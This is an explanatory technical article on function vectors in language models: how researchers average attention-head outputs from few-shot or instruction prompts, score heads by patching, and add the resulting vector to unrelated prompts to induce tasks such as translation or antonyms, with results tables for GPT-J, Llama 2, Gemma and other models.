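# Moving attention-head activations from one task to another in language models

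## Attention heads, few-shot prompts and what it means to move an activation

A language model is a neural network that continues text by assigning a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. If a passage lists English words with their Spanish translations and ends on a new English word, a large enough model will usually continue with the Spanish for that word, even though nothing in the passage asks for a translation. Researchers call this in-context learning. The task comes from the prompt alone, and the model's trained weights don't change.

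When a language model answers a prompt that contains examples, its internal state must come to depend on which task the examples show. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) extracted part of that state. They ran GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on prompts made of English-Spanish word pairs and recorded the outputs of a few internal components called attention heads. They averaged each head's output over the prompts and added the averages together into one vector. Then they gave the model an English sentence that contained no word pairs and stopped just before a definition of "children", and added the vector to the model's state at the last token. GPT-J continued with "niños" instead of the English definition it had produced without the vector.

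Todd and colleagues call this a function vector and ask how "portable" it is. Other work on similar mechanisms uses "modular". How much either word implies depends on what the experimenters moved, where they put it and what they compared it with, so those details need explaining first.

### The residual stream as a running sum

The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or word fragments) and turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. Each layer computes something and adds the result to what is already there, so every token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which all layers contribute. At the last token, where the model predicts what comes next, Todd and colleagues write the state after layer $\ell$ as

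$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the state after the previous layer, $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the layer's $j$-th attention head. Heads move information between tokens. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer and 448 in total.

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, an attention layer joins the short vectors from all its heads end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same output can be written as a sum over heads, by cutting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's vector by its own block and adding the products. The experiments rely on this form because it gives each head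 a separate output vector of the same length as the residual stream. An experimenter can record that vector, delete it, swap it for another, average it over a hundred prompts, or add it to the outputs of heads in other layers and insert the total somewhere else.

The last of these operations also assumes that a vector produced by one layer will have a similar effect when added at another. Todd and colleagues point to earlier work in which swapping adjacent layers of a transformer changed little, which suggests that nearby layers share a vector space. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note on a Columbia University website, explains why the equation itself doesn't guarantee this. The state is a sum of contributions, but each contribution is a nonlinear function of the state before it. A vector added at layer 9 changes what every MLP, normalisation step and head computes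 between there and layer 20, so the state at layer 20 is not just the old state plus that vector. The architecture allows the insertion, but only experiments can show whether it does anything useful.

### Queries, keys and values

A head does two jobs: it settles which tokens to read, and it moves something from them. At token $t$ it computes a query $q_t = W_Q h_t$ from the current state, and for each token $i$ up to and including $t$ it computes a key $k_i = W_K h_i$ and a value $W_V h_i$. (All the $h$'s here come from the layer below, and the $W$'s are matrices that training has fixed.) The head's output is then

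$$a_t = \sum_{i \le t} A_{t,i}\, W_O W_V h_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad A_{t,i} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and the softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to one. So the head compares its query with every key, gives the best matches the most weight and mixes the corresponding values. $W_O$, the head's own block of the large matrix, then stretches the short result to the full width of the residual stream.

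Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine where a head reads, separately from $W_V$ and $W_O$, which determine what it moves. An experimenter can therefore transplant either the head's output or its query state. The output is the result of a lookup in the old prompt. In the translation case, it is mostly a mixture of material from the example answers, since the heads that Todd and colleagues selected attend most to those tokens. The query state is computed before the lookup, so in a new prompt it meets new keys, and the head can fetch something that the old prompt never contained. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) transplanted the query state in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. They copied a query from a prompt that asks for the fruit in a list into a prompt that asks for the vehicle in another list, and the head's attention shifted to the fruit in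 the second list.

### Few-shot, zero-shot and shuffled-label prompts

A few-shot prompt for a task consists of $N$ example pairs and a new input, $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N), x_q$, for which the model has to supply the answer $y_q$. Todd and colleagues mostly use ten pairs, with the letter Q before each input and A before each output. A zero-shot prompt uses the same format but contains only the new input. A shuffled-label prompt keeps the ten inputs but shuffles the outputs among them, so "dog" may be paired with the Spanish word for "table".

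Neither shuffled-label nor zero-shot prompts demonstrate the task, but shuffled-label prompts still show the layout and the kind of answer expected. For translation, the outputs are still Spanish words. Over six tasks, GPT-J with no intervention answered 39.1% of the shuffled-label prompts correctly and only 5.5% of the zero-shot ones. A vector that carried only the output language would presumably add little to a shuffled-label prompt and a good deal to a zero-shot one, so results from the two settings are not interchangeable.

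The term "in-context learning" has a second sense. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the general fall in prediction error as a text gets longer. The paper links in-context learning in this sense to induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Function-vector research concerns the few-shot sense.

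### Replacing a value and adding one

Activation patching means taking an internal value from one run of a model and putting it into another. It needs three runs. In the source run, the experimenter feeds in one prompt and saves the value. In the destination run, the model processes a second prompt normally, to give a baseline. In the patched run, the model processes the second prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the corresponding value with the saved one and compares the output with the baseline.

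Patching can reveal only components that behave differently on the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in values from the same sentence about the Louvre finds the components that deal with the landmark, while values from an Italian version find those that store the language of the prompt. Few-shot and shuffled-label prompts make a good pair because they share layout and vocabulary but differ in whether inputs and outputs match.

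To find the heads that most affect the answer, Todd and colleagues run the model on a few-shot prompt with shuffled labels, overwrite one head's output with its average over correctly labeled few-shot prompts, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises. The average of this rise over prompts and tasks is the head's average indirect effect, and the function vector is built from the outputs of the heads with the highest values. They then add the function vector $v$ to the hidden state $h_\ell$ at a layer $\ell$ about a third of the way up the model, which gives $h'_\ell = h_\ell + v$.

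The two operations test different things. Replacement swaps whatever the head had computed in the destination prompt for a new value, in the head's normal place and at roughly its normal size. Addition keeps the heads' own outputs in the residual stream and adds, at a single point, a vector that combines heads from several layers. The experimenter must also choose how large to make that vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, try many scaling factors and layers and report the best accuracy they find, whereas Todd and colleagues mostly use a fixed layer and no scaling. Wang and colleagues also build a separate vector from each prompt instead of averaging over many. Because of these differences, accuracy figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

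### Sufficient and necessary

Ablation, by contrast, disables a component while the model runs on a prompt it handles well, to see what gets worse. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled because zero is not a special value for the network.

Patching a good value into a bad run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while ablating it, or patching a bad value into a good run, tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing because B is still wrong, but breaking either one ruins the answer. If either A or B is enough, restoring one repairs the answer, but breaking only one has no effect. The second case occurs in language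 models, where researchers have found backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones. The compensation tends to be partial (about 70% in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite), so ablation makes the disabled heads look less important than they are.

Evidence that a set of heads is sufficient to induce a task can be misread in two ways. First, a patched component carries the results of everything upstream of it. When a head's output comes from a few-shot prompt, the earlier layers have already processed the examples, so if patching ten heads is enough to induce translation, those heads carry the task signal but may not compute it. Second, a patch can work by a route that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how this happens when the experimenter patches along a single direction in activation space. That direction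 can combine a component that tracks the concept but affects nothing downstream with an unrelated, normally dormant component that does affect the output. The patch then changes the answer as expected, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the model stores the concept along that direction.

Even a component that passes both kinds of test within one prompt may carry nothing that works in another. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) ablated five heads in Qwen2.5-7B, which damaged its arithmetic with clock times. Restoring the leading head's original activation over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved that activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but a control activation from a prompt with the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338,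 so the patch was not carrying addition.

### What "modular" and "portable" would have to mean

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for subnetworks that implement reusable functions and concluded that common networks fail to reuse them. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, use a stricter test from neuroscience called double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A but not B, and damage to another part impairs B but not A. The result can depend on what counts as a part. In one kind of recurrent network trained on several cognitive tasks, their double dissociation score was 0.00 when they assigned individual units to tasks and 0.47 when they allowed directions across many units.

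This matters for attention heads. If the same few heads serve both antonyms and translation, disabling them should hurt both tasks, and at the level of heads there is no double dissociation to find. Any separation between tasks would have to lie in the vectors that the heads write. "Modular" in this literature is then best taken as a claim that a small part of the model carries the identity of the task, whatever the task is. Together with "portable" it breaks down into five claims, any of which could be false while the others hold:

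1. Few components carry the task. This fails if experimenters have to move a large share of the model's heads before anything happens.
2. The components are shared across tasks. This fails if antonyms, capitals and Spanish each need a different set.
3. The signal is effective in new contexts, meaning prompts unlike the ones it came from. There is a weak and a strong version. Quirke added a function vector to prompts that left the task open, and success on a comparison task rose from 0.267 to 0.800. With an explicit cue for the opposite task in the prompt, success stayed at zero.
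4. Signals are combinable, so that two of them together produce a task that neither produces alone. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, ran a demanding test of this kind on coding models, though on cached keys and values instead of head outputs. They started from a prompt that named neither a function nor a programming language, added one edit for each, and counted a success only if the resulting program passed six unit tests. Pairs of edits worked well. Adding a third, for recursion or iteration, was much harder.
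5. The model itself uses the signal when it does the task from ordinary examples.

The survey *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) would add isolation to the list, meaning that a reusable module should not disturb anything else. Testing for isolation requires separate measurements, because accuracy on the transplanted task cannot show whether anything else was disturbed.

Insertion experiments are least able to settle the fifth claim, even when they succeed, because they show what the model can do with a vector the experimenter inserted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, lists four results needed to credit a mechanism: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the search. For function vectors, researchers have to run the ablation on normal few-shot prompts,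 with nothing inserted, and account for backup heads.

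## Finding the heads that carry a task and building a vector from them

The simplest way to extract a task from few-shot prompts is to use the model's whole state, without choosing among heads. Todd and colleagues averaged GPT-J's residual-stream state at the last token after layer 12 over prompts that demonstrate antonyms, then added that average to zero-shot prompts at the same layer. GPT-J then produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The average evidently contains some information about the task, but mixed with everything else the prompts have in common. Over six tasks, the same method raised zero-shot accuracy only from 5.5% to 9.5%, while a vector built from ten selected heads raised it to 57.5%. Most of the gain therefore comes from picking the right heads, which requires scoring each one.

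### One average per head

The procedure starts with ten-example prompts for a single task $t$, say naming the capital of a country. Todd and colleagues keep only prompts on which the model ranks the correct answer first, so that the recordings come from runs in which it is doing the task. On 100 such prompts they record what every head adds to the residual stream at the last token, the colon after the final "A", where the model is about to answer. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, the average is

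$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

where $P_t$ is the set of prompts and $a_{\ell j}(p)$ is the head's output on prompt $p$. The examples and the final input change from prompt to prompt, so anything a head writes about Peru or Lima in particular tends to wash out. Whatever it writes on every prompt survives, which may include the task but also the question-and-answer layout and the fact that the answers are place names. Averaging can't separate these.

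The search covers only heads because they are the components that move information between tokens, and any information about the task at the last token has to come from the examples. The choice of token also matters. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from eight-example prompts and found that they tend to work only when they come from the colon tokens.

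### Scoring a head by what it restores

The next step patches these averages into a shuffled-label prompt $\tilde p$, one head at a time and only at the last token. A head's causal indirect effect on the prompt is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$ (or of its first token, if the answer has several):

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f\big(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

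Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$, and $:=$ means that a value is overwritten. All later layers recompute with the new value, so the effect includes any changes it causes in them.

Averaging over the set $\tilde P_t$ of shuffled-label prompts for each task, and then over the set $\mathcal T$ of tasks, gives the average indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in \mathcal T}\; \operatorname*{mean}_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_t}\; \mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p)$$

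For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 25 shuffled-label prompts for each of 18 tasks. The answers to these tasks do not appear in the prompt, and GPT-J, given ten examples, does better on them than it would by always giving the most common answer. Each of the 448 heads needs its own patched run on every prompt, for a total of 201,600 runs.

Suppose a task has two shuffled-label prompts, and patching a head raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.16 on one and from 0.20 to 0.22 on the other. The indirect effects are 0.06 and 0.02, so the head's mean for this task is 0.04. If its mean on a second task is 0.01, its average indirect effect over the two tasks is 0.025.

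Real scores are about this size. The highest in GPT-J is about 0.053, which means that patching the best head alone raises the probability of the correct answer by only about five percentage points. The maximum is about 0.047 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model family from Meta, and about 0.037 in the 70-billion version, which has five times as many heads. No single head comes close to restoring a task, so the method adds several together.

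One weakness of the score is that it depends on how well the model does before patching. If the model can guess the answer from the input alone, the probability of the correct answer has less room to rise. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, reran the scoring on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. On shuffled-label prompts, the correct answer already had a mean probability of 0.35 for antonyms but only 0.04 for English-French translation, and the ranking of heads was noisier on the guessable tasks.

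### The heads at the top and their sum

Todd and colleagues take the heads with the highest average indirect effects as a set $\mathcal A$ and add up their averages for the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

This is the function vector. The set $\mathcal A$ is the same for every task, so the antonym vector and the capital-city vector differ only in what the same heads wrote. The number of heads grows roughly with the size of the model:

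| Model | Heads in the model | Heads in the vector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 448 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% |

They settled on ten for GPT-J because zero-shot accuracy levelled off at about that number on most of the 18 tasks, although on some it kept rising. This means they tuned the size of the set on the kind of test that the vector later has to pass. That is a mild form of tuning, since it fixes one number for all tasks, and the scores themselves support a small set. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that most heads score close to zero, with a long tail of a few high values. (The same paper also ranks heads by how similar their outputs stay across prompt formats, and gets an almost entirely different list.)

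Ranking heads by an average over tasks also favours those that serve many tasks, so it may be partly an artefact that one set works for all of them. Adler and colleagues scored GPT-J's heads separately on antonyms, capitals and past tenses, and recovered seven, eight and seven of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues had chosen. On antonyms, the top five were identical. At least in GPT-J, then, these simple tasks do share heads.

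Nine of the ten heads selected in GPT-J are in layers 8 to 15 of 28, and the tenth is in layer 24. Three of the ten also score as induction heads. The heads attend preferentially to the outputs of the examples, which makes sense if they collect information about the task, since the outputs are the first tokens at which the model has access to both halves of a pair.

### Heads that work against the right answer

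An indirect effect can also be negative. A ranking from the highest value down leaves such heads out, but a ranking by the size of the effect lets them in, and there may be quite a few of them. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for them in three small models from the open Pythia family. Each prompt showed four pairs of digits with a label, A or B, and then a fifth pair without one. The label followed a hidden rule, for example A if the digits add up to more than 7. Wang first screened for heads whose contribution to the choice between A and B depended on the example labels, and then patched between prompts with different rules to see in which direction each head pushed. Over three models and two families of rules, this gave 54 "writers", which support the correct label, and 27 "cancellers", which suppress it. (A head can count twice if it qualifies for both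 families.)

Wang then switched off each group on 500 new prompts. Switching off the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule family, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In one combination, switching off the writers lowered the log-probability margin of the correct label by 0.25, switching off the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and switching off both barely changed it. An experimenter who tested the two groups only together would have concluded that they had no effect.

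These models could barely do the tasks. In the case just described, accuracy on a two-way choice was 54.6% with all heads in place and 61.4% without the cancellers, so the same balance may not hold in a model that does the task well. The attention pattern of the writer heads does fit GPT-J. They put 34% to 52% of their attention on the example labels, and the cancellers put 9 to 17 percentage points less there.

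The heads that Wang identified as cancellers on one rule task supported the correct answer when the same model had to produce antonyms. If a head helps with one task and hurts another, its indirect effect averaged over tasks may be near zero, and the standard procedure will then drop it even though it matters to both.

### Selecting heads by how unusual their output is

Adler and colleagues propose a selection that involves no patching. They compare a head's average output on the task with what the head usually writes at a colon:

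$$r^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} - \hat a_{\ell j}$$

The second term is the head's predicted output. To compute it, they measure in ordinary web text how much a head attends on average from one kind of token to another, and combine this with the value vectors at the tokens it attends to. For GPT-J they used a simpler method and averaged each head's actual output at 241 colons in web text. They then rank the heads by the length of $r$ and can build the vector from the $r$'s instead of the raw averages. Once the web-text statistics exist, this takes one ordinary run per prompt and no shuffled labels.

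Ranking heads by indirect effect measures whether a head makes the right answer more likely, while ranking them by deviation measures only whether a head behaves unusually on these prompts, whether or not that behavior is useful.

To compare them, Adler and colleagues took six tasks in Gemma-2-2B, chose ten of its 208 heads by each method, and built the vector both ways from each set. For this test they computed the indirect effects separately for each task. The figures are the share of 120 zero-shot queries (40 held-out words in each of three splits) that the model answered correctly after they added the vector:

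| Task | Heads in common | Chosen by indirect effect: raw averages | Chosen by indirect effect: deviations | Chosen by deviation: raw averages | Chosen by deviation: deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 2 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capital | 2–3 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 3 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Language of a country | 2 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
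| Currency | 2–3 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English-French | 2 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Neither selection method is better overall. The heads chosen by deviation are useless for capitals and currencies, while those chosen by indirect effect do poorly on translation. The deviation method picks heads mostly in layers 6 to 9, and the indirect effect picks them mostly in layers 12 to 15. The clearest pattern is that subtracting the usual output helped the heads chosen by indirect effect, improving accuracy on five tasks and leaving the sixth unchanged. A plausible reason is that the raw averages include whatever these heads output at any colon, which isn't useful in the receiving prompt. For the heads chosen by deviation, the subtraction made no difference or slightly reduced accuracy.

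On GPT-J, where Adler and colleagues used the published list of ten heads, the disagreement nearly disappears. The deviation method picked seven of those ten heads for antonyms, five for capitals and four for past tenses. Its vectors did about as well as those from the published list, scoring 0.84 against 0.86 on antonyms, 0.76 each on capitals, and 0.97 against 1.00 on past tenses. Ten heads chosen at random scored 0.01 or less, so the choice of heads matters a great deal. But two sets that share only four heads can both carry the past tense, so it is safer to say that a small set is enough to induce a task than that it is the only such set.

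Adler and colleagues also argue that the subtraction is essential for selecting heads. When they ranked Gemma's heads by the length of the raw average, accuracy on capitals fell to 0.00. But capitals are a poor test, because the deviation ranking reached only 0.01 on them in the comparison above, and at most about 0.20 with a stronger way of inserting the outputs.

In GPT-2 small, a much older and weaker model, the deviation vector transfers only part of the task. On all 120 capital-city queries, it made the model name a capital, but almost never the right one. The raw averages never produced a capital. In a model of this size, the vector apparently sets the kind of answer without connecting it to the country in the prompt.

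### Instructions instead of examples

A user can also state the task directly, as in "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the extraction procedure to such prompts. The formulas stay the same, but an instruction has no labels to shuffle, so the scoring step needs another kind of uninformative prompt. They tried three replacements for the instruction: a string of tokens to which the model assigns a similar probability, a passage of Wikipedia text of similar length and probability, and an instruction for a different task. The third still indicates that there is a task to do, so it isolates something slightly different from the other two. The top heads differed little across the three, so Davidson and colleagues averaged the scores.

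They had a large Llama model write the instructions from sets of examples, and kept the five that worked best for each task. They then recorded head outputs as before, summed those of the top 20 heads, and inserted the result a third of the way through the model's layers. In the best models, this raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. Instruction vectors did much worse on shuffled-label prompts, where vectors built from examples do best.

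The top heads for instructions and for examples were mostly different. The two top-20 lists shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and only four in Llama-3.1-8B. The top instruction heads also had clearly lower scores than the top example heads, which suggests that the information is spread more widely when it comes from an instruction.

Davidson and colleagues then built vectors from the heads found with one kind of prompt and the outputs recorded with the other. All of these mixed vectors did worse than the matched ones, but in most cases performance dropped less with instruction heads and example outputs than with example heads and instruction outputs. They infer that the heads that matter for instructions also play a minor part when the model works from examples, and that the reverse is less true.

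Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone. The researchers took this as a sign that the vectors carry different information, but their control weakens this interpretation. For some models and tests, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention.

How well instruction vectors work also depends on training. OLMo 2 is an open model family with a released version from each stage of training. Vectors from examples worked in all of these versions. Instruction vectors were weak in the base model, which has only learned to continue text. They improved after fine-tuning on sample responses and again after training on preferences between responses. The final stage, reinforcement learning, added little. However, a base model can often use an instruction vector that it doesn't produce well itself.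 In three of the base models that Davidson and colleagues tested, the vector from the finished version of the same model brought accuracy close to what that vector achieved in the finished version.

### Another way to choose and insert heads for instructions

An overlap of four heads in 20 between instructions and examples is weak evidence that the model handles them with separate mechanisms. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) kept the instructions fixed and varied the selection method, and this also produced mostly different sets of heads. Some of the difference may come from how a causal score ranks many heads with small effects.

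Pham and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation instead of the indirect effect. This method works backwards through the network from the model's score for the answer, dividing the score among the components that contributed to it. The researchers mark by hand the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city", and rank heads by how much of the answer's score passes through each head's attention to those words. This takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt, whereas the indirect effect takes a forward pass for every head. Relevance propagation was about 500 times faster.

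In three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the heads chosen this way gave better zero-shot accuracy than those chosen by indirect effect, by up to 19.4 percentage points. For capitalisation and translation they were the only ones that worked to any useful extent. But this held when one set of 20 heads had to serve all tasks. When Pham and colleagues chose heads separately for each task, the indirect effect did about as well. The weakness seems to lie in the averaging over tasks, then, and less in the causal measure. (There are further ways to choose: Sen Sharma and colleagues, for their query transplants, learned a mask over the heads.)

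Pham and colleagues also inserted each head's average activation at that head, instead of adding one summed vector at a single layer, which raised accuracy by up to 15.6 points. In one example, they tried to make the model translate "I love Yellowstone National Park" from English to Spanish. With heads chosen by indirect effect and a single summed vector, the model kept chatting in English. With heads chosen by relevance propagation and separate insertion, it began in English and then switched to Spanish, but it asked a question about the park instead of translating the sentence.

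The evidence on separate insertion is mixed. Todd and colleagues tried a version of it on GPT-J, adding each head's average at that head's own layer. In zero-shot prompts, it did about as well as the sum on most of six tasks, but better on past tenses and worse on English-French translation. Adler and colleagues found that separate insertion had a clear advantage in Gemma-2-2B, with a mean accuracy of 0.570 against 0.442.

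The sum delivers some heads' outputs at the wrong depth. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues insert the vector at layer 9, but six of the ten heads normally write above that layer, so their contributions arrive early. This mismatch is probably not the main cause of the sum's loss, because the loss in Gemma was almost the same for heads in layers 12 to 15 (0.125) as for those in layers 6 to 9 (0.130). If depth were the main problem, the two losses should have differed.

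### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, used a different criterion to look for what instructions and examples have in common. They applied the logit lens to each head's output and checked whether the resulting words described the task. On prompts about capital cities, the output of one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decodes to words like "cities" and "towns", whether the prompt gives an instruction or examples. On prompts that ask who makes a product, the same head's output decodes to "companies". For antonyms, the outputs of other heads decode to "opposite" and "reverse".

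On average across 17 tasks, 73% of these heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. Yang and colleagues then averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one kind, scaled up the averages, and patched them into zero-shot prompts such as "Japan:". Averages from instructions and from examples had similar effects, while averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, failed to induce the target task. Patching restored about 10% to 90% of normal performance, depending on the task.

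The 73% figure is not directly comparable with the four or seven heads in 20 that Davidson and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues list a head if one of its top ten words matches a prepared list of terms on at least 10% of prompts. This is a lenient test, and it measures what a head writes, not how the head affects the answer. The patching results are stronger evidence, because patching in outputs recorded from an instruction had much the same effect as patching in those recorded from examples.

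## Inserting the vector into an unrelated prompt

Todd and colleagues insert a task's vector into a new prompt with a single addition. GPT-J processes the prompt as usual until layer 9 of 28, where they add the vector to the residual stream at the last token. The remaining layers then predict what comes next from the changed state. In larger models, they also add the vector about a third of the way up, at layer 15 of 44 in GPT-NeoX and layer 26 of 80 in Llama 2 (70B). They chose this depth because it works well in practice. Adding the vector in the last third of the layers has almost no effect.

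For a one-word answer, they add the vector once. For free text, they add it at the end of the prompt and again at every token GPT-J generates, which keeps steering the model toward Spanish.

These experiments, from October 2023, are the original evidence that a task signal can work outside the prompt it came from. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) reported a close relative of the function vector on the same day, according to the project page of Todd and colleagues. GPT-J was already two years old, and newer models have since superseded every model in both papers. The results therefore show that the transfer is possible, but not how common it is. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) later tested both methods on up to 36 models, with very uneven results.

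### English sentences with a Spanish vector

The Spanish vector comes from prompts that list word pairs under the letters Q and A. The sentences that received it are ordinary English, and they break off where GPT-J would normally explain a word or describe what it brings to mind. Todd and colleagues give seven examples in an appendix:

| Word | The sentence breaks off after | GPT-J alone | GPT-J with the Spanish vector |
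|---|---|---|---|
| children | The word "children", means | "offspring of the human species" | "niños" in español |
| foods | The word "foods", means | "food" in the sense of "food" and "drink" | "alimentos" |
| attacking | a remark about looking the word up in a dictionary | "to attack" | "atacar" |
| computer | the same remark | "a machine that computes" | computador |
| find | When I think of find, I usually | think of the command line | think de encontrar |
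| tomb | When I think of tomb, I usually | think of a tombstone | pense en cámara de sepulcro |
| shoes | When I think of shoes, I usually | think of the ones I wear | pense sobre zapatos |

GPT-J produces Spanish in all seven, and the translation is nearly always correct. For "tomb" it writes something like "burial chamber", though "tumba" would do. The grammar around the translation is worse. "I usually think" should be "pienso", and "think de encontrar" is half English.

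The text after the translation varies. With "children" and "find", GPT-J returns to English and starts the same sentence again. With "attacking", it continues almost entirely in Spanish, writing a sentence about having read a book and found the word "atacar", but starting it with the English "I". After "tomb", the next sentence starts with "Cuando". The other three continuations mix the languages. For example, GPT-J repeats the remark about the dictionary and switches to Spanish halfway through.

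The French vector has similar effects. With the vector added, GPT-J completed a sentence leading up to a synonym for "link" with "lien", then explained in French that "lien" can be understood as a synonym of "lien". Todd and colleagues take such continuations as a sign that the vector captured more than the one-word task it came from. They may be right, but there are two more ordinary explanations. They add the vector at every generated token, so it keeps pushing the model toward French. And once a text contains some French, any language model becomes more likely to continue in French. Adding the vector only at the first token would help distinguish these explanations.

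The Spanish outputs are selected examples, and they come without a success rate for sentences of this kind. For French and several other tasks, Todd and colleagues did measure one. They put many different words into five sentence frames, let GPT-J generate five tokens, and checked whether the correct answer appeared among them. The figures are percentages with the vector added:

| Sentence frame (x stands for the input word) | French | Antonym | Past tense | Plural | Capitalized |
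|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 51.2 | 55.2 | 49.3 | 82.9 | 94.3 |
| When I think of the word "x", it usually means | 41.7 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 72.2 | 84.5 |
| When I think of x, I usually | 19.0 | 61.1 | 16.1 | 36.0 | 76.1 |
| The remark about the dictionary | 45.6 | 46.0 | 55.8 | 81.1 | 97.8 |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 44.2 | 52.7 | 57.2 | 77.0 | 81.5 |

Without the vector, GPT-J gave the French translation at most 0.3% of the time, the past tense and the plural each less than 1% of the time, and the antonym at most 2.7% of the time. It capitalized the word 3.7% to 12.5% of the time. So the effect is large, but the Spanish examples overstate it. In these sentences, the French vector works about half the time in the first frame and at most half the time in the others.

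French, past tenses and plurals all do worst in the third frame, probably in part because of the five-token limit. The frame ends before a verb, so GPT-J usually writes "think of" first and has three tokens left for the answer. A French word can easily take two or three tokens. Antonyms hold up better, perhaps because Todd and colleagues kept only antonym pairs made of single-token words.

The antonym results are also the most striking, because the vector works against the meaning of the sentence. With it, GPT-J outputs "finite" as the meaning of "limitless" and "divorce" as the meaning of "marriage". The last frame contains the word "synonym", yet GPT-J still produces an antonym about half the time (with a standard deviation of 11 points across runs), such as "correct" for "erroneous". Quirke's function vector failed to override an explicit cue for the opposite task, so whether the vector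 or the text determines the output seems to depend on the task, the model and the cue.

For capital cities, the researchers used different frames and allowed ten tokens. The vector raised accuracy from 3.9% to 56.7% after "A couple of years ago I visited x, and", and from 7.4% to 72.4% after "When you think of x,". A third frame, about what to visit in a country, leads to the capital fairly often even without the vector, and accuracy there rose from 23.2% to 70.4%. The texts are fluent and on topic, but not always true. GPT-J's completion for Italy recommends Rome and calls it the largest city in the world, and its completion for Thailand makes much the same claim about Bangkok. Both count as successes because they are scored only on whether the capital's name appears. The examples without the vector contain no such error about city sizes, but there are too few texts to tell whether the vector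 makes false statements more common.

### Question-and-answer prompts

Most of the evidence comes from prompts in the layout that also produced the vectors. The main results are averages over six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capitals, English-French translation, past tenses and plurals. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels with vector |
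|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

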